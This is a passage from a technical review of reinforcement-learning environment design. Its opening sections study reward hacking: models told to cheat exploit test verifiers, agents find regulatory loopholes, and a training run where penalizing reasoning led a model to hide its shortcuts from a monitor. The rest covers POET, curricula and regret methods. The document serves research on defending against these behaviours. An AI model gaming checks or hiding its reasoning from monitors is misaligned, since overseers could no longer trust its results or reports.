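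2. **Search for an exploit.** The hacker gets up to three attempts per round to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code but cannot edit it. A judge then decides whether a rewarded attempt was really a cheat.
3. **Patch.** The fixer studies the successful attack alongside examples of honest solutions, and changes the verifier, the workspace or the list of files.
4. **Review the patch.** A reviewer rejects any patch that drops an important check without replacing it, hides the tests or changes what counts as finishing the task.
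5. **Replay honest solutions.** Every stored solution must still pass.
6. **Solve the task afresh.** A solver that sees only the original instruction must also pass. Its solution joins the store.
7. **Repeat.** If any check fails, the fixer gets the reason and tries again. If the patch passes, the hacker attacks the new version. The loop normally ends when the hacker runs out of successful attacks or after 15 rounds.

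The fresh solution catches mistakes that replaying stored solutions misses. In a task to build an image classifier, one patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the list omitted a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The solver failed, and the fixer added the file without removing the new defences.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as hacker and fixer on Terminal Bench, then tested the repaired environments with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. They gave the hacker the verifier's code to compensate for using a weaker model.

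### Repeated repair and one-off repair

The table gives Opus 5's success rate per attempt on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. For the attack columns, the researchers told the model to cheat and gave it either no further help, descriptions of published exploits, or the verifier's code.

| Environment | Honest solving | Attack, no help | Attack, published exploits | Attack, code in view |
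|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Verifier isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| One repair, no checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |

Isolation accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in unaided attacks, but it hardly affects a model that can read the verifier's code, because that model can look for outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts instead of tampering with it. The later rounds mostly help against these attacks. Even after 15 rounds, Opus 5 cheated at least once in three attempts on 72% of the tasks when it could read the code.

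The one-off repair started from the same isolated environment. The hacker made up to 45 attacks, and the fixer then wrote one patch against up to 15 of the successful ones. The full loop cost about six times as much, but the extra cost doesn't seem to explain its advantage, because after two rounds, with at most six attacks, the loop already did better than the one-off repair with the same validity checks.

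Repeated search works better because a patch can have its own flaws. In a task based on Astropy, an astronomy software library, one attack disabled the function that compared the agent's results with the expected ones. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the next attack overwrote it. Later attacks faked the answers to particular tests or ended the test run early, and each led to another patch. The one-off repair left the original comparison function open to tampering, and Opus 5 cheated in all three attempts with the code in view, but failed to cheat in all three against the version from the full loop.

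Repairs also worked better when the hacker could see the code. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the hacker during repair, Opus 5's later attacks, made with access to the code, succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the full method.

Results on other collections were mixed. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks fell from 93.1% to zero, but attacks with the code in view still succeeded 81.1% of the time. SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, is closer to what a language-model designer might produce. On 155 of its tasks, the success rate of unaided attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and the honest solve rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

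### Repairs that reject honest work

A fixer that only has to block attacks can succeed with a verifier that rejects everything, much as the maze designer can wall in the goal. The loop's last three checks are meant to prevent this. When Zeng and colleagues removed them, Opus 5's honest success fell to 71.2%, while its attacks when it could see the code fell only slightly further, to 57.5%.

An earlier version of Zhong and colleagues' loop produced a KernelBench verifier that stopped every attack in their tests but also rejected every honest solution. That version checked patches only against a reference solution. The fixers blocked a standard way of submitting custom code, and the loop didn't detect the mistake because the reference solution never used that method. A further repair relaxed two of the defences and brought honest success back to 92% for one test model and 98% for another,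 while the attacks still failed.

That version also let fixers share patches between tasks. The final verifier for one KernelBench task contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer. Sharing saves work when tasks use the same checking code, but it can also spread a bad patch. One fixer narrowed its defences after noticing that they blocked honest solutions, but later updates from the shared pool restored the broader version.

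Rajan found a similar problem with tests that a language model wrote to strengthen weak verifiers. A second model read the new tests and judged that they had repaired 10 of 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran the tests, 65 of 105 failed on the correct solution. Some checked for the opposite of what the software was supposed to do. Discarding the faulty tests left 3 tasks repaired, and asking the first model to try again raised this to 9. The wording of the second request made no difference, so the gain came from running the tests and retrying.

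### Repairing the rules during training

None of these attack rates come from an agent trained in a repaired environment. Zeng and colleagues leave such training to future work, and it would probably be a harder test of the repairs. If a trick works once in a hundred attempts, three attempts will miss it 97% of the time. In a training run with a thousand attempts, the agent would find it about ten times, and each success would make the agent more likely to try it again. The weaker model could also already solve all 102 tasks. On a task where honest work almost never succeeds, even an unreliable exploit could earn more reward.

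Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) study repair during training in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. The agent, a language model, writes a plan for getting a good outcome under the rules, such as the cheapest possible flight, and a second model simulates the result. The prompt never tells the agent to look for loopholes. After each round of training, the system writes a rule against any loophole that worked and adds it to the agent's next prompt.

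The reward for a plan is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it breaks a rule against an earlier loophole} \\ q + 0.5 & \text{if it is valid but does not beat the best score so far} \\ q + 1 & \text{if it is valid and beats the best score} \end{cases}$$

where $q$, between 0 and 1, is the plan's rank among the valid plans from the same round. The agent therefore loses all reward for repeating a banned loophole, and earns extra for finding something that scores higher.

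On the real regulations, the agent rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that authorities had closed. Without training, the model found 43% when given the same kind of growing list of bans. Training itself seems to help agents get around new rules, so attacks by models that are not learning may understate what a trained agent would find.

The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these environments. The best scores mostly came early, but the agent kept finding new loopholes throughout. Some later plans followed the wording of the new rules but used the same underlying trick. Liu, Mou and colleagues conclude that patches written by language models often close only shallow exploits, because they forbid a visible form of the behaviour without removing the reason it earns reward.

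This is a serious objection to automated repair, but it applies less directly to software verifiers. A written ban leaves the scoring method unchanged, whereas Zeng and colleagues' fixer can change the program that assigns the reward and test whether the attack still works. The Astropy task shows that executable patches can be shallow too, at least at first. The regulation experiments also use language models to simulate outcomes and identify loopholes, so they are better evidence that agents adapt to patches than of how often agents would succeed in practice.

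Other changes to training did not solve the problem either. Multiplying the penalties already in the rules by up to 20 delayed the agent's discovery of its first loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found. In three environments, making the agent's outputs less random reduced the share of known loopholes it found from 70% to 57%, mainly by narrowing its search. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour made only a slight difference.

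### Repair compared with penalties

A training team can also leave the verifier alone and penalize cheating when a monitor detects it. If a cheat passes the verifier with probability $a$, the monitor detects it with probability $d$, and the penalty is $\lambda$, the expected reward for cheating is

$$a - \lambda d$$

Repairing the check lowers $a$, the chance that a cheat passes, while the effect of a penalty depends on $d$, the chance that the monitor catches the cheat. Suppose passing earns a reward of 1, a cheat always passes, the monitor catches 80% of cheats, and the penalty is 1. Cheating then earns 0.2 on average, less than the 0.3 from honest work that succeeds 30% of the time. But if the agent learns a cheat that the monitor catches only 20% of the time, cheating earns 0.8.

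An agent's written reasoning is a useful place to look for cheating. MIRI quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. But if a penalty for cheating depends on that reasoning, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the rationale out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have made the change look better than it was. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

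This was a single accidental run, so it is weak evidence about penalties in general. A penalty based only on the agent's actions would not directly reward the agent for not mentioning them, but it could still favour cheats that the monitor misses. Leaving detected cheats out of the training data has a similar weakness, because the undetected ones remain and still earn reward.

Repairing the check avoids one of these incentives, the incentive for the agent to hide its reasoning. Suppose an agent uses the same exploit twice but mentions it in its reasoning only once. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions the exploit, the attempt that doesn't mention it earns more. Once a patch closes the exploit, both attempts fail, so hiding the reasoning doesn't help. The agent still has an incentive to find another flaw, which might be unknown to both the hacker and the monitor.

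The two methods can work together if the monitor's findings go to the fixer instead of into the agent's reward. The fixer would then receive exploits that the agent discovered in training as well as those the hacker found. Exploits that the monitor misses would remain unfixed, so the hacker would still have to search for them independently.

Zeng and colleagues' repairs cost an average of $1.45 per task for Terminal Bench and $4.42 for KernelBench, not counting some of the judging and review. Removing an exploitable task is cheaper, but the agent loses whatever it would have learned from it. Some tasks can only be removed or redesigned. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task in which an agent must securely erase a file by overwriting it several times. From inside the task's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so changing the verifier cannot reveal whether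 the agent did the work.

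## Whether changing environments free agents from local optima

Repairing a verifier deals with agents that earn reward without doing the work, while an agent in a local optimum earns too little reward. In the row of squares described at the start, a new starting position was enough to free the agent. In larger problems, it is harder to tell whether changing the environment had this effect, because an agent that trains under a designer may do better for several reasons. Its levels may be easier, more varied or better matched to its ability, or it may have had more training.

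A convincing test would measure every agent on the same final task after the same amount of computation. It would compare the designer with

- training from scratch on the final task, to see whether the task traps an ordinary learner at all,
- random levels, to see whether variety is enough,
- easy levels without any adaptation, to see whether a gentle start is enough, and
- a hand-made curriculum, to see whether the designer finds anything a person would not.

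It would also have to show that the agent was stuck and not just slow, by training it for longer without success. Each of the main experiments meets only some of these requirements.

### How POET works

The idea of changing the problem to escape a local optimum comes partly from evolutionary computation. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that an objective function can mislead a search, because the steps that lead to a solution may not look like progress towards it. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes and maze-solving neural networks together. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and solutions.

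Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two weaknesses in this scheme. Nothing pushes a network to improve on a maze it has already solved. The algorithm also discards any new maze that no current network can solve, even if one of them could learn it with a little training.

Their own algorithm, POET, trains simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. A walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body or using force, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. POET keeps up to 20 terrains at a time, each with its own walker, and begins with flat ground and a randomly initialized network. It then repeats four steps, some of them only at intervals:

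1. **Mutate.** A terrain can produce offspring once its walker scores at least 200 there. The algorithm makes 512 candidates by randomly changing settings such as the height of stumps, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground.
2. **Filter.** Each candidate inherits its parent's walker. The algorithm rejects the terrain if that walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to the terrains least like earlier ones, and removes the oldest when the population is full.
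3. **Train.** Every walker takes one optimization step on its own terrain.
4. **Transfer.** The algorithm tries the other walkers on each terrain, both as they are and after one training step there. If one of them beats the resident walker, a copy takes its place.

The upper limit of 300 is well above the score for solving a course, so the filter also lets in some terrains that a walker can already finish. The population therefore includes both terrains that walkers are still learning and terrains where they can only become more efficient.

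For the training step, POET uses evolution strategies instead of the policy gradient methods common elsewhere in this field. The algorithm adds random noise to the network's weights, runs each noisy copy through the whole course, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\big(s_1\epsilon_1 + s_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + s_n\epsilon_n\big)$$

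Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $s_i$ is that copy's score on the course, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $n$ is 512. This is still a local search that only tests policies near the current one, so it can get stuck much as a policy gradient method can.

### The walker that stopped kneeling

One of POET's first walkers learned to cross flat ground on its knees. This worked, but standing would have been faster and used less energy. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of the flat terrain with small stumps and placed a copy of the kneeling walker in it. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and step over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tested it on the original flat ground, where it beat the kneeling walker and replaced it.

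After 3,000 iterations, the standing walker scored 349 on flat ground. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off and trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for as long, its gait stayed essentially the same and it reached only 309. This is good evidence that the kneeling walker was stuck, because extra training in the same environment did not help.

The case also shows that a change of environment frees an agent from a local optimum only if it moves the policy away from that optimum and the new policy then performs well enough in the original environment to replace the old one. Kneeling is a local optimum on flat ground but not among stumps, so training among stumps can move the policy away from it. But if the stump-trained walker had at first scored below the kneeling one on flat ground, POET would have rejected the transfer, even if a few hundred more iterations would have made it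 better.

Part of the improvement may come from POET resetting the walker's learning rate and noise scale to their starting values whenever it creates a terrain or accepts a transfer. Without a reset, the noise would have shrunk to about a third of its original size by iteration 1,175. Larger noise lets the search test policies further from the current one, which could help a walker leave a local optimum on any terrain.

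### Three controls

Wang and colleagues first trained five new walkers from scratch on each of five terrains that POET had solved, for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 among high stumps, 24.0 on steep descending steps and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps. POET had exceeded 230 on all five. The new walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a hard obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. One lowered a foot into the first gap and balanced there until time ran out.

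The second control was a direct-path curriculum, which is close to what a person might build by hand. It started from flat ground and moved towards a chosen target terrain. At each stage, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or increased by one step. The walker advanced to the next stage when it scored 200, the same score that lets a POET terrain produce offspring. Each attempt received as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its ancestors, including transfers.

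The researchers graded terrains by how many of three thresholds they met. The thresholds for stump height, gap width and roughness were 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard hard version of the task. Agents trained with the direct-path curriculum often solved targets that met one threshold but failed on those that met two or three. The researchers ran the curriculum five times on each of 18 targets, so a single unlucky run does not explain the result.

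The third control was three more runs of POET without transfer. None of these runs solved a terrain that met all three thresholds, though the runs with transfer did. The runs without transfer also covered significantly less of the space of possible terrains. This control is the most informative of the three because it kept the mutation and filtering rules the same. However, it removed the resets that come with each accepted transfer as well as the transfers themselves.

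All the targets were terrains that POET had already solved. Unlike the controls, POET could select which problems to work on. The comparison shows that POET solves some terrains that the direct methods don't. It doesn't show that POET would solve a terrain somebody chose in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee this.

The two methods had equal numbers of training steps only in a narrow sense. A direct-path attempt got as many steps as POET used along one line of descent, but POET could find that line only by maintaining up to 20 terrains for 25,200 iterations. That is roughly half a million training steps per run, on top of the trials for candidates and transfers. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. All of that computation matters to someone who needs a single course solved, and the researchers did not test the direct-path curriculum with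 that much.

### What Enhanced POET added

The original algorithm judged whether a terrain was new by comparing its obstacle settings, so it could recognize only predefined kinds of differences. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares how the walkers rank on each terrain. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first among tall stumps. A new terrain that changes the ranking probably demands a different skill.

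To compute this measure, the algorithm scores all current and past walkers on the terrain, clips very high and very low scores, and converts the rest to ranks. A terrain's novelty is its average distance from the five terrains with the most similar ranks. The method needs no knowledge of walking, but it took 82% more computation than the hand-designed measure to reach the same range of difficulty.

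Under a stricter transfer rule, an agent from another environment replaces the current agent only if it beats the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This rule cut replacements from about 50% of attempts to 22%, and POET reached the same difficulty with 80% of the computation. Many of the original transfers therefore probably succeeded by chance.

The researchers also replaced the fixed list of obstacles with a small evolving neural network that generates the terrain. They measured progress by counting the terrains that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET later solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations with the old obstacles, but was still rising at 60,000 with the neural network. The original system had stagnated because it ran out of new terrains, which no improvement in the walkers would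 have fixed.

The new experiments also addressed an objection to the first ones, that evolution strategies might be a weak learner. Wang and colleagues took 15 terrains from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They tried to solve each with evolution strategies and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. Each learner trained either directly on the target terrain or through a hand-made curriculum that raised the height of the ground from zero to full scale in steps of 2%. They made five attempts per combination, 300 in total. Each attempt had as many simulated steps as POET had used to solve the target, including the steps for the target's ancestors and for attempted transfers into them.

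Both learners solved early terrains, but neither could solve a late one directly, so evolution strategies are not the only learners that get stuck in local optima. The curriculum also did significantly worse than POET on the late terrains. However, POET trained its walkers with evolution strategies, so these results do not show how much it would help a policy gradient learner.

Enhanced POET produces specialized walkers rather than one that handles every terrain. When the researchers tested the walkers from the first 80 terrains of a run on all 80, most did well only on terrains much like their own, and walkers from late terrains often failed on early ones. A team that wants one policy for many situations would still need a way to combine these specialists. A full run took 12 days on 750 cores, or about 216,000 core-hours.

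### Fourteen curricula on five robots

POET's experiments had no control that trained on random easy terrain. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas included one when they compared 14 curricula in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026). They trained five simulated four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK. They ran each curriculum five times on each robot, for 350 runs in total. Every run used the same PPO learner, with 300 million simulated steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the others.

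Eight numbers describe a terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. A difficulty setting $d$ shrinks any terrain towards flat ground:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}})$$

At $d = 0.1$, a 5 cm stair becomes 5 mm high. A robot succeeds if it never falls and finishes far enough from where it started.

Three of the curricula are forms of domain randomization. The first draws terrains uniformly at full scale, the second makes them easier by shrinking them to $d = 0.1$ throughout training, and the third picks a random $d$ for each terrain.

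The hand-designed curriculum follows common practice in training legged robots. It runs 256 terrains side by side, each at one of 11 difficulties from flat to full scale. A terrain gets one step harder if at least half of the robots on it succeed, and one step easier if they cover less than half the distance they should. The remaining ten curricula are versions of replay, ACCEL and PAIRED, which uses regret to train its level builder.

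The researchers tested the trained robots on four sets of terrain. Three were random, at $d = 0.25$, $d = 0.5$ and full difficulty, and the fourth was a held-out set of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. For each robot and terrain set, the top group consists of the curriculum with the best average and any others not significantly below it. With five robots and four sets, a curriculum could be in at most 20 top groups.

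The table gives success rates for Go1 and Barkour. "Random" means random terrain at $d = 0.25$.

| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out | Top groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform levels | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 0 |
| Easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% | 4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% | 7 |
| Hand-designed, driven by success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% | 13 |
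| Robust replay | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% | 0 |
| Replay scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% | 5 |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% | 11 |
| ACCEL with edits that add difficulty | 49.4% | 42.2% | 51.1% | 41.6% | 5 |
| The same, scored by learnability | 57.0% | 41.4% | 59.9% | 37.2% | 4 |
| ACCEL scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 59.0% | 30.1% | 7 |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% | 1 |
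| PAIRED with one-way imitation | 29.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 0 |
| PAIRED with two-way imitation | 24.6% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 35.2% | 7 |
| PAIRED's regret with ACCEL's editing | 33.3% | 40.7% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 5 |

On random terrain, training on easy levels alone did almost as well as the hand-designed curriculum for both robots, and far better than training on uniform levels, possibly because the test terrain, at $d = 0.25$, resembles the easy levels more than the full-scale ones. That similarity can't fully explain the gap, because at $d = 0.5$, which is much harder than anything in the easy curriculum, Go1 succeeded 46.8% of the time after easy training and 18.8% after uniform training. Even on full-difficulty terrain, which matched its training levels, uniform training was in no top group.

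The results were different on the held-out terrain. Training only on easy levels left Go1 about 7 percentage points behind the hand-designed curriculum, and Barkour about 14 points behind. For Barkour, replay scored by learnability did poorly on random terrain but performed best on held-out terrain. A team that tested only on random terrain would have picked the wrong curriculum for Go1, Go2 and Barkour.

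Results on the other robots make it hard to rank the curricula in general. On W01-TEK, nearly every curriculum worked, with uniform levels at 84.5% on random terrain and most of the rest between 80% and 91%. On Spot, all 14 curricula did poorly, scoring between 14.1% and 17.9%. Plain PAIRED reached a top group only on Spot. PAIRED with two-way imitation led all four sets on that robot, scoring 23.2% on the held-out terrain, but the same variant scored only 0.2% on Go2.

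On Go2, some runs never learned to walk. Training on uniform levels gave an average success rate of 51% on flat ground, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Training on easy levels gave an average of 64%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. One failed run out of five would produce about that difference. Starting on easy terrain doesn't guarantee success, though, since ACCEL scored by learning progress also starts there and its results on Go2 varied just as widely.

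These failures are the closest this benchmark comes to a local optimum. On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising when training stopped, so agents trained on uniform levels may have been learning slowly rather than stuck. Whether a method makes the top group also depends on how much its runs vary. On W01-TEK's random terrain, a curriculum that averaged 70.3% made the top group because its five runs differed so much, while easy levels, which averaged 90.2% with little variation, just missed it. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

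Methods given the same number of simulated steps also got different amounts of training. Replay and editing methods spent between a fifth and a quarter of their steps scoring levels without training on them. PAIRED, by contrast, had an advantage because the step count left out its second learner's steps, and its runs took almost twice as long. Most runs finished in under an hour on one graphics processor. The hand-designed curriculum needs no stored levels or regret estimates, so it would be a sensible first choice for a new robot.

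### When the agent stops being able to learn

An agent may stop improving because its network has changed during training in ways that make further learning difficult, rather than because it is in a local optimum. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, using Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles in small, medium and large sizes.

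When agents trained with prioritized level replay for 2 billion steps, their networks' weights kept growing, most of all on large puzzles. On those puzzles, the agents' predictions also became worse at distinguishing promising situations from poor ones, and their internal representations became less varied. The replay method kept giving high priority to large puzzles that the agents rarely solved and learned little from.

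The researchers then kept the curriculum the same and changed the learner. They limited the size of the network's weights and had it predict a distribution over ranges of returns instead of a single number, which makes training less sensitive to large prediction errors. Together, the changes improved success with replay, ACCEL and learnability sampling. On large puzzles, limiting the weights accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers extended training on small puzzles to 5 billion steps, the original agents' return fell, while the stabilized agents' return kept rising.

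Some stagnation that seems to come from the curriculum may therefore come from the learner. The curriculum and the learner also affect each other, because replay chooses levels using the agent's predictions. With the more stable learner, the same replay rule gave levels lower priority scores, and the agent's attempts were shorter.

These experiments do not show that adaptive curricula cause the damage. Domain randomization improved with the same changes, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues stress that growing weights and poor predictions might be symptoms of failure as well as causes. But the results weaken comparisons that use one learner for every curriculum, such as the quadruped benchmark, because a curriculum could rank low if it puts more strain on that learner. Someone whose agent has stopped improving might try a more stable learner before building a designer.

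### When theory predicts that a curriculum helps

Several theorems give conditions under which a sequence of easier tasks helps an agent learn a hard one more efficiently. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* that solving tasks in sequence can take less computation than solving the hardest one alone, with no need for an exploration bonus. The result requires some regularity conditions on the curriculum.

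*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) defines the benefit by a simple comparison. If stage $i$ needs $N_i$ samples and learning the final task directly needs $N_{\text{direct}}$, the curriculum is more efficient when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} N_i < N_{\text{direct}}$$

A curriculum can exponentially reduce the number of attempts an agent needs if each stage takes only a root of the number needed to learn the task directly. Suppose a task requires six correct choices in a row, each from ten options, and gives a reward only at the end. Random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a curriculum rewards one further choice at a time and the agent remembers the earlier ones, each stage takes about ten attempts (the sixth root of a million), or about 60 in total.

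The difficulty is making each stage quick to learn. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) treats a curriculum as a network of prerequisites, in which an agent that has mastered one level needs at most $m$ further training interactions to master the next. A path of $L$ levels then takes at most about $mL$ interactions. But the limit of $m$ per level is assumed, and most of the curriculum's benefit comes from that assumption. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly assumes that each earlier task is simpler by a constant factor and can tolerate larger errors.

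POET's direct-path control curriculum changed the terrain in small steps, but its walkers still got stuck partway. Slightly widening a gap is a small change in the terrain's settings, but it may require a jump that the walker has never made. Levels have to be close in the skills they require, which can't be determined from the settings alone. Enhanced POET's novelty measure is one attempt to detect this closeness from how walkers perform.

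*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) gives a condition under which training from easy to hard has a higher guaranteed minimum performance than ordinary training. Ordinary training could still perform better in practice, because either method may do much better than its guaranteed minimum. These results also concern the value of an existing curriculum, and do not show that a learned designer would find one.

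### Easy levels, adaptation and stored solutions

The quadruped benchmark gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from easy levels and how much from adaptation. The table shows how much each of the two non-adaptive alternatives improved on uniform levels, as a percentage of the hand-designed curriculum's improvement.

| Test | Easy levels only | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
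| Go1, random terrain | 97% | 96% |
| Barkour, random terrain | 98% | 40% |
| Go1, held-out terrain | 54% | 79% |
| Barkour, held-out terrain | 29% | 58% |

On mild terrain like the training levels, starting with easy terrain accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On unfamiliar terrain, a wider range of difficulty also helps, and moving robots to harder or easier terrain according to their success accounts for a further 21% to 42% of the improvement. These shares are approximate because the hand-designed curriculum also keeps the same 256 terrains throughout training, while the randomized versions keep drawing new ones. They cover only the two robots with the clearest differences.

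The earlier result for ACCEL's two-legged walkers is consistent with this, since starting from easy terrain mattered more for them than it did in mazes. The need for an easy start would also explain why uniform replay helped so little on the robots. If almost every stored level is too hard, better selection among them cannot provide an easy start.

POET stopped solving its hardest terrains when it could no longer move walkers between terrains. The direct-path curriculum, which had no collection of other walkers to draw on, also failed on these terrains. It began on flat ground, moved on only after success, and had five attempts at each target, so easy levels, adaptation and a few fresh starts were not enough. These results are the best evidence that keeping many solutions helps agents escape local optima, though they come from one kind of simulated walker and one group of researchers, and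 POET had selected the targets itself.

The case for a *learned* designer is much weaker than the case for changing the environment. POET mutates its terrains at random, and the most successful robot curriculum follows a fixed rule. PAIRED and its two imitation variants were the only curricula in the benchmark that trained a network to build levels, and outside Spot they mostly did worse than simpler methods. The benchmark included no method that keeps a population of agents. Comparing POET with the hand-designed robot curriculum on the same targets, chosen in advance, and with the same total computation would show whether storing solutions is worth the computation it takes.

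## Keeping the designer aligned with the true objective

A designer adjusts training to raise its own score, and that score is only a stand-in for what the people running the training want. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, offer a way to describe the gap. Their subject is open-ended search, in which an algorithm such as POET keeps producing new problems and solutions with no fixed end point. They distinguish

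- the ideal objective, which is what the experimenters want, including that the system does no harm,
- the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm optimizes, and
- the agent incentives, which are what a trained agent ends up pursuing.

Their main example is biological evolution. Its explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, and hunger helped with both in the environment where humans evolved. They point out that in rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

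A learned designer adds a second explicit incentive, because its score is separate from the agent's reward. Suppose a team wants a robot that can find its way around any building. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in simulation, and the designer is scored on the robot's estimated regret. The reward may leave out something the team cares about, such as not bumping into people, and the designer's score may favour buildings where the robot learns nothing. The robot may also learn a wrong goal that happened to be rewarded in training, and a language-model designer may have habits from its earlier training that the score doesn't measure.

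Ecoffet and colleagues think explicit incentives are less closely tied to the ideal objective in open-ended search than in ordinary training. Accuracy is a fairly direct measure of what people want from a classifier, whereas rewarding a designer for regret is closer to a guess that this kind of pressure will produce good agents.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Beukman, Coward and colleagues show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that even a designer that measures regret perfectly can get stuck. For example, two T-shaped mazes might look identical to the agent but have the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going the wrong way earns -1. The best the agent can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew which maze it was in would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes and training cannot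 lower it.

The designer can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns nothing. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a designer that maximizes regret converges to showing each T-maze half the time and never shows an ordinary maze. An agent that fails every ordinary maze still counts as a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is the 1 it cannot avoid in the T-mazes. A designer that maximizes learnability would also favour the T-mazes, because a guessing agent solves each one half the time.

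The remedy is to solve a series of smaller games:

1. Train the agent and designer until they settle.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the designer has been using.
3. Start a new designer that may choose only from the remaining levels, and train the agent's behaviour in all other situations.
4. Repeat until some designer has used every level.

Let $\Theta'$ be the levels used so far, $\pi$ the current policy, and $\mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta')$ the set of histories (everything the agent has seen and done in an attempt) that $\pi$ can produce on those levels. The new policy has the form

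$$\pi'(a \mid \tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{if } \tau \in \mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta') \\ \bar\pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is free to change. Regret on the old levels stays the same, because the agent behaves there exactly as before. At equilibrium, the largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise, because the agent could always have kept its old policy.

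The practical version, ReMiDi, keeps several stores of levels, runs robust replay on each in turn for a fixed number of steps, and rejects any level that the agent could not tell apart from those in an earlier store. One test was a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The designer could reveal the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied all rewards by ten. Guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, compared with at most 2 when it is visible. Robust replay therefore trained almost entirely on games with hidden answers, and its agent chose roughly at random even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did just as well when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible.

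With simulated robots, the designer could choose between walking and a task that required guessing an invisible correct action. The four robots trained with ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344 at walking, while those trained with robust replay scored between −50 and 126.

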